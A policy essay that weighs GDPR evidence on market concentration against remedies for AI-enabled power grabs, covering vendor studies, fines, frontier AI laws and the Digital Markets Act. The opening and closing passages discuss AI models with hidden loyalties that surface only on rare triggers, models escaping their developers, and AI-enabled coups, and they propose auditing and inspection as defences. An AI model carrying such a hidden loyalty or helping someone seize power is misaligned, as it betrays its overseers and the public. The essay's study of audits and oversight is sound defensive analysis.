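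The AI safety researchers base their remedies on how they think a coup could happen. Auditors would check AI models for hidden loyalties, militaries would not deploy systems that put one leader's orders above the law, and several independent institutions would have access to the best models. The table compares how much each side's remedies would help with the other side's problem.

| Remedy | Against today's data power | Against an AI-enabled coup |
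|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling behavioral predictions | Removes a main reason to collect surplus data | Little effect |
| Rights to refuse collection and delete data | Helps, though other people's data may still reveal much | Makes opponents somewhat harder to find |
| Breaking up dominant companies | Gives users more alternatives | Helps if it prevents a decisive lead, but may intensify a race |
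| Audits for hidden loyalties | Could also expose hidden commercial bias | Directly addresses secret loyalties |
| Limits on military use | Little effect | Prevents one leader from commanding an army of machines |
| Shared access to the best models | Little effect, and could spread surveillance tools | Removes one group's exclusive advantage |

Audits for hidden loyalties in AI models could also help the older critics. An auditor could give a model pairs of tasks that differ only in who benefits, and check whether it favors one person. The same method could show whether an assistant favors hotels that pay its developer. But testing alone could miss a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances. If one request in a million triggers it, 10,000 random tests have about a 1 percent chance of finding it. Auditors would therefore also need to see how the developer trained the model. Companies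 would resist this for commercial reasons, whichever kind of bias the auditors were looking for.

Both sides have reasons to support a warrant requirement for purchased data, protection for employees who report abuses, and close scrutiny of mergers between leading developers. A voter can support any of these without deciding how likely a permanent dictatorship is. The probability matters more for risky measures, such as giving several institutions access to models that could help someone build a weapon.

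Competition policy is the most likely source of conflict. Someone worried mainly about monopoly would want more companies at the frontier and would distrust any agreement among them to slow down. Someone worried about a reckless race might welcome that agreement and fear the extra competitors. They could agree on rules that stop one company from buying its rivals, but they would probably disagree about breaking up a leading developer.

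## What the GDPR did to market concentration

A law that limits what data companies may collect can end up helping the largest of them. Zuboff wants strict limits and Doctorow wants smaller companies, so their remedies could conflict. The best evidence on this comes from the GDPR, which the European Union (EU) passed in April 2016 and began to enforce on May 25, 2018.

### What the law requires

The GDPR applies to organizations in the EU and to foreign ones that target people there. It defines personal data as all data relating to a person, including the identification number in a browser cookie (Johnson 2023, *Economic research on privacy regulation*). People have the right to see, correct, delete and transfer their data, and to object to its use. A company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data, such as a contract or the person's consent. Consent must be an active choice,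 so a box ticked in advance doesn't count. When asking for consent, the company must list every other company that will receive the data. Companies must also collect no more data than they need, audit what they do with it, and report breaches within 72 hours. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

Economists had reasons to expect these rules to favor large companies. Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. If lawyers and new software cost €100,000, a company with €1 million in revenue spends a tenth of it on them, while a company with €1 billion spends a ten-thousandth. Well-known companies may also find it easier to get consent. Someone who uses Google's search, maps and email every day may agree to its terms without much thought, but has little reason to agree to those of an advertising company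 they have never heard of.

The GDPR also makes it riskier to share data with another company than to move it within one. If a newspaper lets an outside firm count the visitors to its website, the newspaper has to tell its readers about the firm and may be liable if the firm breaks the law. A company that runs its own website and counts the visitors itself avoids this problem. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) note in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* that the European Commission had predicted in 2012 that the law would instead help competition and make Europe a more attractive place to do business.

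### How a shrinking market can become more concentrated

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up squared market shares, so it can rise when a company leaves the market. If three companies have 50, 30 and 20 percent, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the smallest closes and the other two end up with 60 and 40 percent, the index rises to 3,600 + 1,600 = 5,200.

Suppose the three companies held 100 million personal records between them, and the two that remain hold 80 million. The leader's share has risen from 50 to 60 percent, but its records have fallen from 50 million to 48 million. People have more privacy by this measure, even though the market is much more concentrated. The index would have stayed the same if each of the three companies had lost a fifth of its records, because it depends only on their relative sizes.

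### Websites and their vendors

Most websites rely on outside companies, called vendors, to sell their ad space, count their visitors or host their videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (*Privacy & market concentration*, 2022) measured how websites' choice of vendors changed in 2018. They started with the 2,000 most popular websites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world as a whole. They were able to scan 27,303 of these sites, and did so 14 times between May 23 and December 3. Their software opened each home page as if the visitor were in France and recorded which vendors the page contacted.

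Within a week of the deadline, the average website had cut its vendors by about 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4, with most of the drop coming within a few days. Websites tended to keep the biggest vendors. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. The HHI rose 17 percent for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and 25 percent for advertising vendors, from 348 to 436. The final version of the paper, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, gives the same overall results.

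These index values seem tiny next to 2,500, the level above which American regulators at the time called a market highly concentrated. They are low partly because a website can use many vendors at once and partly because Johnson and colleagues counted each Google service as a separate vendor. Google's services together accounted for 28.8 percent of all links between websites and vendors before the deadline and 31.9 percent a week later. Squaring those percentages gives about 829 and 1,018, so an index that treated Google as one company would have been several times as high.

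Some of the narrower markets were already highly concentrated. In the market for measuring a website's audience, which Google Analytics dominates, the index rose from 4,116 to 4,355. A merger that raised the index by even 100 points in such a market would have drawn regulators' attention. Google and Facebook account for all of the overall increase. When Johnson and colleagues excluded the two companies, the overall index fell slightly after the GDPR, from 46 to 43.

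They also tested whether consent explained the increase. The index rose by 25 points both among websites that had installed a tool to ask visitors for consent or tell them about cookies and among those that hadn't. Few websites named their vendors in these notices, so visitors could hardly have favored the familiar ones. The websites chose to keep Google and Facebook, perhaps because they thought these companies offered better services or were more likely to comply with the law.

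Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, including a full year before the deadline. They also found that concentration rose, but much less. Their concentration index, which treats Google as one company, rose 1.7 percent, from 951 to 967. Google's overall share rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 percent. It gained 1.4 percentage points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, but lost 1.1 in video and audio players, where it had about three quarters of the market.

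The two studies' results may differ partly because the data were collected in different places. Peukert and colleagues' main data came from computers in California, and a website could keep using its usual vendors for American visitors while using fewer for Europeans. Johnson and colleagues saw what a French visitor would have seen, so their results are probably a better guide to the law's effect in Europe. Peukert and colleagues also included many more small websites, which made most of the cuts in vendors.

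### New companies and apps

A market can also become more concentrated if fewer new companies enter it. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU, the United States and other countries between January 2014 and April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States after the law took effect. The relative decline was about 31 percent for companies that relied heavily on data. The economists' paper, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found considerably smaller effects after the law passed in 2016 but before it took effect in 2018.

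*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021), a later summary of the three economists' work, reports that first funding rounds for EU companies fell by 17.8 percent. Relative to the United States, the number of deals fell by 22.2 percent for foreign investors and by 12.1 percent for investors from the company's own country. Foreign investors may have found it harder to judge how strictly a national regulator would apply the law.

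Comparisons with the United States can exaggerate what Europe lost. If each region had 100 deals a month and investors moved ten from Europe to the United States, Europe would lose 10 percent of its deals but end up with 18 percent fewer than the United States. Something else that affected only Europe in 2018 could also have caused part of the decline.

Jin, Leccese and colleagues (*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, 2025) addressed this second problem by also comparing industries that depend heavily on data with those that don't, in both Europe and the United States. A general slowdown in Europe should affect both kinds of industry. They found a 19.2 percent relative decline in European funding rounds that had American investors and no EU ones. The result makes it more likely that the GDPR was responsible, but it covers only one type of deal, and the data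 still end in 2019.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) make the most dramatic claim about new products in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run, mostly because of apps that developers never created.

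According to a 2022 response from the University of Oxford, the study probably overstated how many apps the GDPR removed, because it had no control group and left out an important variable. A control group is especially important here because Google runs the store and can remove apps for its own reasons. The number of apps is also a poor measure of competition, because thousands of apps with hardly any users could disappear without changing any company's market share. The fall in new apps is more worrying, since one of the apps that never launched might have become a competitor to a large company. But the remaining apps became less intrusive, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

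### What happened to the data

The GDPR may have reduced the amount of data some companies had by more than it reduced the data's value. In *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (2023), Aridor, Che and Salz used records from an online travel company that could observe people on other businesses' websites. After the GDPR required people to opt in, the company observed 12.5 percent fewer consumers. But it could track the remaining consumers for longer, and they were worth more to advertisers on average, which made up for some of the loss.

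This may have happened because privacy-conscious people used to delete their cookies before the GDPR. Suppose a woman does this after every visit to a travel website. If she books a flight on her fifth visit, the company sees four people who left without buying anything and one who bought a ticket on their first visit. Once she can refuse tracking altogether, these misleading records disappear, and the company can predict other people's behavior more accurately. Viljoen argues that one person's data reveals information about others, but in this case one person's refusal to be tracked can also make others easier to predict.

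The law also led ordinary companies to store and process less data. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a global cloud computing provider. They found that EU companies reduced the data they stored by 26 percent and their data processing by 15 percent, compared with similar American companies. A chart in NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU’s Data Privacy Requirements* shows a gradual decline that reached about 35 percent seven quarters after the law took effect.

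Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR made data 22 percent more expensive to use. This raised companies' total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because most of them spend little on data, so the effect on a typical business was probably mild. But the law applied to more than 20 million companies, with no minimum size, and the cost could have been severe for a small company whose whole business was data. The estimate also may not include one-time expenses such as legal advice.

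### Whether higher concentration was a bad result

Someone who wants fewer companies to track them could see the vendor studies as good news. One of the GDPR's main principles is that companies should collect and share less data, and websites did cut their vendors. According to Johnson and colleagues, links to Google's services fell by about 5 percent and links to all other companies' services by about 18 percent. Facebook was present on 45.0 percent of the websites, down from 49.8 percent. Google and Facebook gained market share while receiving data from fewer websites.

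The concentration index also rose more among vendors that probably used personal data (19.3 percent) than among the others (5.6 percent). Google and Facebook could therefore have become stronger relative to their competitors even though both lost some data. An advertiser that wants to reach people across many websites will choose the company with the most complete records, so Google may keep its advantage as long as its rivals lose more data than it does.

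Like the cookie experiments, the vendor counts leave out what people type into Google's search engine or write on Facebook. Neither vendor study measured prices, so neither shows whether Google used its larger share to charge more. Johnson and colleagues cite a newspaper analysis suggesting that Google's and Facebook's revenue grew faster than Europe's digital advertising market in 2018. This is consistent with their results, but both companies might have outgrown the market even without the GDPR.

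Much of the increase in concentration also disappeared quickly. By the end of 2018, the average website had about as many vendors as before the deadline, and the overall index was only 0.6 percent higher. The main exception was advertising, where websites still used 6 percent fewer vendors and the index was 6.3 percent above its earlier level. Peukert and colleagues also found a lasting decline in third-party cookies on the websites the law covered, but not in the total number of outside services that websites contacted.

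The law may still have been affecting the market after the recovery. The number of vendors per website had grown by about 6 percent in the year before the deadline, so without the GDPR it might have been higher by December. The later months are also hard to interpret because Apple began blocking cross-site tracking cookies more strictly in September 2018 and a new version of Firefox came out in October.

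Researchers can't easily separate these causes because the GDPR also changed websites it didn't cover, leaving no group that clearly shows what would have happened without the law. Peukert and colleagues found that websites outside the EU with no European audience contacted 2.2 percent fewer third-party services after the GDPR, compared with 7.6 percent fewer for EU websites with an EU audience. Some global companies probably found it cheaper to use one set of rules everywhere.

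The short-run increase in concentration is well supported because two teams found it using different data and it came soon after the deadline. The long-run effect is much less certain. Advertising may have stayed somewhat more concentrated, but a 6 percent difference after six months is weak evidence about later years.

### Fines and the largest companies

Weak enforcement of the GDPR could explain why Google and Facebook did so well, in which case the fault would lie with regulators rather than the law. If regulators had made both companies comply strictly from the start, websites might have been less willing to keep using their services.

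There is good evidence that enforcement was weak in the first years. Regulators issued few fines in 2018, and 21 of the 30 national authorities said in a later survey that they didn't have enough staff, money or technical resources. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters, which for Google and Facebook is Ireland. Johnson points out that companies may choose their location to get a more lenient regulator.

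The French regulator got around this by using its national privacy law. In December 2020, two and a half years after the deadline, it fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over their use of cookies. In January 2022 it fined Google another €150 million and Facebook €60 million. These were large fines by European standards, but €100 million was less than 0.1 percent of Alphabet's 2019 revenue. The GDPR's maximum fine, 4 percent of revenue, would have been more than $6 billion.

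Regulators did fine the largest companies. By September 2022, a public list of GDPR fines contained 1,279 cases worth about €2 billion. Most were for €10,000 or less, while the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google. In May 2023, Meta received a €1.2 billion fine, the largest up to that point, for processing Europeans' data in the United States.

All of these large fines came too late to prevent the increase in concentration. But lenient treatment of Google and Facebook doesn't fully explain the increase, because regulators were also lenient toward small vendors in 2018, and websites dropped those vendors anyway. If websites had favored Google because they saw nobody enforcing the law, concentration should have kept rising as the months passed without fines. Instead it peaked a week after the deadline, when websites knew least about what regulators would do, and then fell.

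That pattern suggests that fear of enforcement pushed websites toward the largest vendors. Johnson and colleagues also found, in support of this, that websites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as websites whose visitors were mostly European. A company with revenue of €1 billion a year, €20 million of it from Europe, could face a fine of 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. That would be €40 million, twice its European revenue, so the company would have a strong reason to be cautious even if the chance of a fine was low.

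Stricter enforcement could therefore have affected concentration in either direction, depending on whom the regulators punished. Fining websites for using careless vendors would probably have driven more of them to Google. Orders that stopped Google from using data illegally could have reduced its advantage. By June 2023, four EU regulators had ruled that Google Analytics was illegal because it sent Europeans' data to the United States. Peukert and colleagues had found Google's largest gain in the analytics market, but their data end in 2018, so they can't show whether these rulings led websites to switch to competitors.

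## What the GDPR evidence suggests for laws on AI power

The GDPR applied to companies of every size, and websites responded to its deadline by dropping small vendors and keeping Google. Most rules for AI developers instead reserve the heaviest duties for the largest companies. This addresses the fixed cost of compliance, which is one reason the GDPR might have favored large firms, but it doesn't address several others.

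### What an audit costs

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay for a $5 million audit each year. A developer with $20 million in revenue would spend a quarter of it on the audit, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.025 percent. The small developer might have to close or sell itself to the large one, even if its model was safer. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the small developer pays nothing and the large one still pays $5 million.

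Because of the exemption, a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million suddenly owes 1 percent of its revenue, which is a tenth of its profit if its profit margin is 10 percent. That is unwelcome but unlikely to stop it from growing.

A small developer that is exempt from audits could still lose business because it hasn't had one. A hospital that fears blame for a bad purchase may prefer an audited model, much as websites in 2018 seem to have thought Google the safer choice. The exempt developer could pay for an audit voluntarily, but it would then spend the quarter of its revenue that the exemption was meant to save. Cheaper audits might help small developers more than the exemption does.

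Compliance costs matter much less for companies that build frontier models. The $5 million is about 1 percent of the estimated $480 million it cost to train Grok-4, so a company that can afford to build such a model can afford the audit. The GDPR's lesson about fixed costs therefore applies mainly to smaller companies that build specialized models or products.

### Where four laws draw the line

The main laws on frontier AI apply to models based on the computing power used to train them, measured in arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about four months to reach 10^26, the threshold in all three American state laws. The table shows each law's status in early December 2026 and who has the heaviest duties under it.

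| Law | Threshold for the heaviest duties | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
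| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |

The Illinois audit has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three state laws could face a federal challenge. An executive order directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws they think obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

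New York's test originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. The state later adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Revenue is a good measure of whether a company can afford an audit, but a poor measure of how much power its AI systems could give it. For example, the original test would have covered a startup that raises $3 billion, spends a third of it on one training run and sells nothing. Under the new test, that startup has only the lighter duties that apply to every developer above 10^26 operations.

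A threshold set at a fixed number of operations also becomes outdated. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those will be ordinary by 2030 standards. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a developer could also match today's 10^26 model in four years with about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold. The European Commission can partly guard against this, because it can change the threshold and apply the strictest duties to a model that falls below it.

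These laws weren't written mainly to limit power. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack. A developer whose executives slowly gained influence over a government might never cause such an incident. The laws could still help outsiders learn what a developer has built.

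### Why deletion doesn't reach a trained model

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data deleted, but a trained model can still be influenced by the data after its developer deletes it. Suppose a simple model predicts an apartment's rent by averaging four known rents, $900, $1,000, $1,100 and $1,400. It predicts $1,100. If the tenant who pays $1,400 has her record deleted, the model still predicts $1,100 until somebody recalculates the average from the remaining three rents and gets $1,000.

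The owner of that model can easily subtract her rent. But a language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes many of them slightly with each batch of text. Each change depends on the batches that came before, so her contribution isn't a separate quantity that an engineer can subtract. The sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without her data, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, but it is hard to prove that these remove the data's influence rather than just stop the model from repeating the data. A developer can also filter the model's answers, which may protect her in practice but doesn't change the model.

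Data-protection authorities have disagreed about whether the GDPR covers trained AI models themselves. In July 2024, Hamburg's authority argued that language models don't store personal data, so people can exercise their rights over what goes into and comes out of a system but not over the model itself. That December, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a stricter view in Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that authorities must judge case by case how likely it is that someone could extract the data. An authority might order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to delete the training data or even the whole model.

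Deleting a whole model would reduce its owner's power, but removing one person's data from it would have almost no effect, because the model would still write software just as well. A strict new limit on collecting data could even protect the leading developers, who would keep the models they had already trained while new competitors had to train theirs on less data than the leaders had used.

### Fines and who pays them

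Weak enforcement was one of the GDPR's clearest problems. The privacy group noyb fought the Irish regulator for ten years before Meta received its record fine in 2023, according to Clubic's *On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage* (2026). Frontier AI should be easier to police in one way, because a regulator has only a few developers to watch. But a ten-year delay would be far worse if the balance of power can shift in months.

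The American penalties are also small. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York cut its maximum fines to the same amounts, from $10 million and $30 million. If each missed audit in the example counted as one violation, a developer would save money by skipping the $5 million audit every year and paying the fine instead. It would probably still do the audit, because customers and investors would ask why it hadn't, but the fine would add little to that pressure. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

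### Europe's plans to loosen the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. A company can already use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest", needs the data to pursue it, and can show that people's rights don't outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board accepted in 2024 that AI developers may sometimes meet this test. The proposal would state in the law that companies may use personal data for AI on this basis.

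The EU's member states, which negotiate in the Council, moved the clause into the law's non-binding introduction in May 2026 and put it back into the main text in September, according to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026). They agreed on a common position on October 21. The European Parliament hasn't adopted its own position, so negotiations between the two can't begin and the GDPR remains unchanged.

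Max Schrems, the activist who founded noyb, calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" and thinks it would presume that AI companies' interests come first (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, 2026). That seems too strong. According to TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l'UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l'AI* (2026), developing AI wouldn't count as a legitimate interest by itself, and a company would still have to explain why it needed the data and weigh the effects on people. But the Council did drop the Commission's plan for an unconditional right to object, leaving people with the GDPR's ordinary right, which a company can sometimes override.

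White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, but Noyb argues that a new provision on pseudonyms would put many user and tracking numbers outside the law. Both could be right, because the provision could narrow how courts apply the definition without changing it.

Looser rules wouldn't necessarily help small companies. Critics of the Omnibus point out that most European firms lack the data and capital to compete with the American giants, which would therefore gain most from permission to use old posts and chats. Large companies can benefit from strict rules because compliance is expensive for smaller rivals, and from loose rules because they already hold the most data. Lawmakers can avoid this by treating companies differently according to size. For example, the Council's position would let public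 bodies charge very large companies more for reusing government data, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026).

### Opening Google to its rivals

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses concentrated power more directly. It imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms businesses need to reach their customers. The European Commission decided in its 2026 *DMA Review* not to propose changing the law, so generative AI still isn't a separate category. But the Commission already applies the DMA to AI features within services the law covers, and is considering whether some chatbots count as virtual assistants, a category the law lists.

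In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to give rival AI assistants access to Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, uses, such as voice activation. It also ordered Google to share anonymized search data with competitors, including AI services that search the web. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google has appealed both orders. Google apparently also wants the court to suspend the data-sharing order during the appeal, since it can't take the data back if it wins. By early November, the court hadn't announced a date for its decision on the suspension.

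The search data order widens access to Google's search data and restricts how it can be used. Companies that receive the data may not try to identify users or combine it with other datasets, and independent auditors will check that they comply, according to European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* (2026). If the order works, competitors will be able to improve their search services without Google losing any data. The order would do much less for a company that lacked the computing power to train a good model.

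Europe has begun to address computing power too. The Commission is considering whether to name Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers. Together they hold 55 percent of the European market, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (2026). A separate proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is meant to triple the EU's datacenter capacity within five to seven years. It is still at an early stage. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) describes a draft response that two members of Parliament presented in November.

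### Fewer developers or more

Sharing search data helps competition but puts privacy at risk, because each company that receives the data might leak it. Lawmakers face a much more dangerous version of this tradeoff when they regulate frontier AI.

The case for few developers starts with systems that could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Each developer of such a system is another target for thieves and another company that might cut corners. If each has a 1 percent chance a year of letting its model escape, the yearly chance that at least one does is about 3 percent with three developers and 26 percent with thirty. A few companies can also agree to slow down more easily than thirty can. Open release is the hardest case because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

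The argument for having many AI developers is that rivals can check each other. If one company or government has the only powerful system, nobody else can test its claims, defend against it or offer customers an alternative. Officials who restrict AI for good reasons may also leave that control to successors with worse motives.

Suppose a lone developer has a 12 percent chance of seizing power over some period, that this chance is divided by the number of equally capable developers, and that each developer adds 1 percentage point of risk from accidents and theft. The total risk is then roughly 13 percent with one developer, 7 percent with three, and 13 percent again with twelve. Nobody knows the real figures, and someone who thinks a power grab is nearly impossible will want far fewer developers than someone who thinks it likely. But spending on security makes it safer to have more competitors.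 If better security cut the added risk to a quarter of a point per developer, the total would fall to 4.75 percent with three developers and 3.5 percent with six.

### Inspection without more copies

Outside inspection could reduce both dangers without changing the number of developers. Auditors can examine a model inside the developer's datacenter, so there is no extra copy to steal. They could check the model's security and whether it has a hidden loyalty. The Illinois law may not require this much. Latham & Watkins describes the law's audit as a check on compliance, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the developer satisfied.

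Lawmakers could instead give the right to inspect to several independent bodies, such as a legislature's audit office, a court-appointed panel, and an institute in an allied country. If each had a 20 percent chance of missing a hidden loyalty, and their errors were independent, all three would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But if they all relied on the same records from the developer, false records could mislead all three.

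Inspectors can expose a problem, but they can't match the developer's AI workforce. If a president's lawyers could use a thousand copies of the best model to defend an illegal order, the judges might need the same model to keep up. A law could reserve some of the developer's computing power for courts and legislatures, but the developer, or a government that controlled it, could still cut off their access in a crisis. Courts and legislatures could avoid this by running copies on their own machines, but that would create more places from which the model could be stolen.
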